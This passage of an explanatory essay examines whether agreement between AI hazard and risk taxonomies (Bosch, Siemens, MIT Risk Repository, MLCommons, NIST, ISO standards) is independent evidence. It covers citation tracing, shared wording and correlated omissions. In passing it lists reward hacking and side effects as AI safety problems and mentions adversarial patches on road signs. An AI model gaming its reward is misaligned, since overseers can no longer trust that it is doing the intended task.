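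The Siemens team might still have found all nine hazards without Bosch, since each has at least one other source. A citation also doesn't prove that an entry's content came from the cited work. Schnitzer and colleagues cite the 2020 Bosch paper for concept drift, although the Bosch entry describes only data drift.

Bosch also influenced the standards. Abrecht and colleagues write that their safety concerns inspired several academic publications and upcoming standards such as ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. If parts of the standard came from Bosch's list, the standard is not a fully independent check on that list, and finding brittleness in both is weaker evidence than it seems. Abrecht and colleagues don't identify the parts, and they have some reason to overstate their list's influence. But they also report that a publicly funded German project, Safe AI for Automated Driving,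 organised its safety argument around the concerns, so other companies in the project would have known them.

According to the INCITS crosswalk, ISO/IEC 5339 takes most of its trustworthiness list from two earlier ISO/IEC documents, a vocabulary (ISO/IEC 22989) and the 2020 overview of trustworthiness (TR 24028). A characteristic that appears in all three therefore probably reflects a single decision. NIST's framework is a better independent check. INCITS says the NIST group worked independently of the ISO/IEC 5339 group, though with "some shared foundations" in the vocabulary. The crosswalk leaves safety and privacy blank on the ISO/IEC side, and NIST's seven characteristics have no counterpart for controllability, predictability or dependability.

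MLCommons, an industry group, published hazard categories for language models so that others could adopt them. *SalamahBench*, an Arabic safety test, sorts 8,270 harmful prompts into twelve of these categories. It reports that developers of other datasets and of safeguard models, which screen text for harmful content, have also adopted the scheme. Llama Guard 4, one of the safeguard models it tried as a judge, labels harm by the same scheme.

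Sharing a scheme makes results easier to compare, but adopters also inherit its omissions. The twelve MLCommons categories include defamation and hate speech but not political disinformation. If ten datasets used them, all ten would lack that category because of one decision at MLCommons. *SalamahBench* describes it as a drawback that some organisations still use their own definitions, since this complicates comparison, but those organisations are more useful to consult when looking for gaps.

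### Shared authors, dates and wording

Authors don't cite everything that influenced them, so the engineer needs other signs of borrowing, and she can start by checking for shared authors or committees. Two documents that share either are not independent, even if neither cites the other. This also affects counts in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery and colleagues based its domain scheme on *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Laura Weidinger and colleagues, 2022), and note that their collection contains several similar taxonomies, including papers related to that one. The repository counts each as a separate framework.

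The MIT team's search methods make such connections more likely. Of the 74 documents, 13 came from following citations forwards and backwards, and 40 from suggestions by experts, some of whom had written documents already in the collection. Together these make up 72% of the documents (own arithmetic). Both methods are sensible ways to find as many documents as possible, but they favour documents whose authors know each other's work.

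The team also chose its starting points partly by how often others had cited them. For the causal scheme it used Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2016), the fifth most cited of the papers it had identified. Yampolskiy sorts dangers by whether they arise before or after deployment, and by whether the cause is inside or outside the AI system. Other authors are most likely to have read the widely cited taxonomies, so when a later framework fits the MIT scheme well, both may derive from the same earlier work.

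Wording and grouping can reveal that one taxonomy derives from another, even without a citation. Weidinger and colleagues list six areas in this order: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. The first six of MIT's seven domains cover nearly the same areas in the same order. The subject doesn't require human-computer interaction to come fifth, so even a reader who didn't know the history could guess that one scheme came from the other. The robot and the vase in the 2019 Microsoft and Harvard list are an even clearer sign of borrowing. If two lists both contain "privacy", that is weak evidence of a common origin, because almost anybody would think of it.

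A search for shared wording misses paraphrases. The Siemens list includes "inappropriate data splitting" and cites the 2020 Bosch list, where the entry is "inadequate separation of test and training data". The two names share only the word "data".

Dates can rule out some borrowing, but drafts circulate long before publication. In 2023, Schnitzer and colleagues cited ISO/IEC's report on functional safety as a source for seven hazards, although the report came out in 2024. Their bibliography dates it to 2022, so they presumably used a draft. The Bosch concerns could likewise have influenced ISO/PAS 8800 while a committee was still writing it.

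These tests can show borrowing, but none can prove that two lists are independent. The engineer could still use them to group the lists into families and count each family once. For robustness, the two Bosch lists are one family, and ISO/PAS 8800 probably belongs to it. The Siemens entry cites both Bosch and the ISO/IEC report, so it adds no new origin. The Volkswagen and Valeo list appeared in the same year as the first Bosch list, which makes copying less likely, though engineers in one country's car industry go to many of the same meetings. The six documents that agree about robustness therefore have at most three separate origins.

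### Missing the same thing without copying

Lists with separate origins can still share an omission if nobody at the time was in a position to notice the problem. AI agents are a recent example. They became products in about eighteen months, while regulations and standards take years to negotiate, so no binding framework in the timeline by Galdon Clavell and colleagues dates from after agents arrived.

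In the coverage map, 11 of the 18 frameworks have no match for the agentic category. Four of the 11 are IEEE standards on specific subjects such as privacy or transparency, which had no reason to discuss agents, and the blank for the MIT Repository is probably a mapping error. The other six come from very different bodies: ISO/IEC, the Council of Europe, NIST, the OECD, the World Wide Web Consortium and China's TC260 committee. Someone who compared their documents in 2024 would have found no disagreement about agents and might have concluded that the subject needed no entry.

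Timing doesn't explain all six blanks. TC260 released the second version of its framework in September 2025, when agents were already on sale. Eticas mapped that framework only by whole category, so it may have missed a match.

Environmental harm has a similar history. According to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, early taxonomies omitted it, but it now has the cleanest agreement across frameworks of any category in their taxonomy. The early taxonomies' shared omission was not evidence that the category didn't belong.

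*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Builders of critical systems sometimes have several teams write the same program and use the majority result, expecting separate teams to make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random test cases.

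Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates (own arithmetic from the published test statistic). In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

*Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990), which Knight and Leveson later wrote with Susan Brilliant, examined the faults. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases, different errors caused failures on the same inputs, even in quite different algorithms.

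The same can happen with taxonomies, where a possible failure corresponds to a test case and omitting it from a list corresponds to a wrong answer. Suppose the 40% chance that each of the five independent lists misses a failure is only an average. Half of all failures are easy to think of, and each list misses 10% of them. The other half are hard, and each list misses 70% of them. About 8% of all failures are then missing from all five lists, instead of 1%, even though no list was copied from another. Nearly all of these missing failures are hard ones.

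The factor of ten from the experiment won't carry over to taxonomies, because it comes from one programming problem and from students who shared a specification. Taxonomy authors vary more in background, which should make their omissions more independent, but unlike the students they can read each other's work. They also have no fixed specification, so two authors can miss the same failure because both left its subject out of scope.

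The papers on agent failures share a limitation of this kind. Albayaydh and colleagues left out work purely on robots and included papers that analysed errors on benchmarks, annotated records of agents' runs, or examined the benchmarks themselves. These methods are unlikely to record a failure that appears only after an agent has worked in an office for several months, even if the annotators worked independently.

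### Copying what is right

Agreement between taxonomies may still be evidence when one borrowed from another, since later authors may have copied an entry because it was right. Taxonomists ought to read earlier lists, and a team that considers an earlier entry and keeps it has in effect reviewed it. The Siemens team could have left out the Bosch entries if its experience with industrial systems had contradicted them.

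How much a later list's agreement with an earlier one adds as evidence depends on whether the later authors would have dropped a bad entry. There are some signs of selection. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, discusses five problems, and the 2019 Microsoft and Harvard list includes three of them: side effects, reward hacking and distributional shift. It omits safe exploration (how a system can try new actions without doing damage) and scalable oversight (how people can supervise a system when checking everything is impractical). Both are arguably research problems more than failures, so leaving them out was reasonable.

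When they revised the Bosch list, Abrecht and colleagues kept all nine old concerns, even after feedback from specialists in driving and safety. All nine may have deserved to stay, but list-makers rarely have much reason to remove an entry, because leaving out something important may damage their reputation, while an unnecessary entry only takes the reader a minute. An entry's survival in later lists is better evidence when the authors had a rule for excluding things. NIST restricted its generative AI list to risks with existing empirical evidence, so each entry has at least met some standard.

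Adopting a taxonomy for convenience is even weaker evidence that it is complete. *SalamahBench* gives compatibility with emerging practice and support for detailed annotation as its reasons for following the MLCommons categories. Neither reason requires believing that the categories are complete.

Reviewing a list also checks the entries on it more thoroughly than it checks for missing ones. A specialist who reads "insufficient labelling quality" can compare it with cases she knows, but she will notice that data poisoning is absent only if she thinks of it herself. The MIT team addressed this by testing Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy, one of the most comprehensive available, against entries from many other documents. They added categories for the entries that didn't fit, including a whole new domain. So borrowing a list need not preserve its gaps, provided that somebody tests it against outside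 material.

### What a list of separate origin adds

The Bosch and Siemens lists both lack an entry for physically impossible predictions. The engineer learned this from the Volkswagen and Valeo list, and could not have learned it by comparing the other two. A single real failure of this kind proves that the Bosch and Siemens lists are incomplete, but agreement between lists cannot prove them complete, however many lists agree.

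Abrecht and colleagues discuss two more lists of problems with neural networks that show the same contrast. Schwalbe and colleagues name four weaknesses: black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic, and instability. Kuwajima and colleagues name missing specifications of requirements and design, and a lack of interpretability and of robustness. Both lists, like those from the car industry, include networks that nobody can interpret and outputs that change too easily. The engineer can be confident that these two problems are real, but they were already on her list. She should look into "incorrect internal logic" because it has no obvious place on the Bosch list, although its definition may turn out to overlap with misalignment.

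The most useful new lists often start from different material. The taxonomies made from GitHub bug reports and Reddit complaints, discussed earlier, each contain entries that established schemes lack. Eticas, a firm that sells audits, based its taxonomy on its own audits of more than fifty AI systems in twelve sectors, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues admit that it is most detailed for the sectors they have seen most often. They conclude that poor governance is the main cause of real incidents, arguing that systems discriminate because no process required anybody to check for discrimination before deployment. They publish no count to support this, and selling audits gives the firm a reason to believe it. Still, someone who reads only technical papers about networks might never consider a missing check as a cause, and the engineer can easily find out whether her own company requires that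 check.

Taxonomies with separate origins can still be merged later. IBM has added the Eticas taxonomy to its own software library, and Eticas maps its entries to IBM's Atlas. Anyone who compiles a list from that library in a few years may combine the two taxonomies without knowing which entries came from the audits. One extra column recording the origin of each entry, as Schnitzer and colleagues included, would preserve that information.

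Disagreement is especially informative when both sides give reasons. In their trial on a power grid, Schnitzer and colleagues judged deliberate attacks on the network's input extremely unlikely, because an attacker would need enormous effort to feed the system false data. They kept lack of robustness on the worksheet because the measurements are noisy. Willers and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about attacks on cars. A printed patch beside the road reaches the camera of every passing car, so attackers don't have to break into the vehicle and their attacks spread much more easily. The two teams disagree because a current sensor inside a grid is harder to reach than a street sign. The engineer's network reads street signs, so she should keep the attack on her worksheet.

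Schnitzer and colleagues require a team to give written reasons for each hazard it strikes out, and a reader can challenge those reasons. When a list omits a failure without explanation, the reader learns less, because she can't tell whether its compilers rejected the failure or never thought of it.

A reader comparing taxonomies who has time for only one more list should choose it by origin rather than by length or reputation. A sixth catalogue from the literature on neural networks will probably repeat the robustness entry and cite some of the same papers. A garage's records of camera faults would make a short and untidy list, but the mechanics who kept them are unlikely to have read the Bosch paper.
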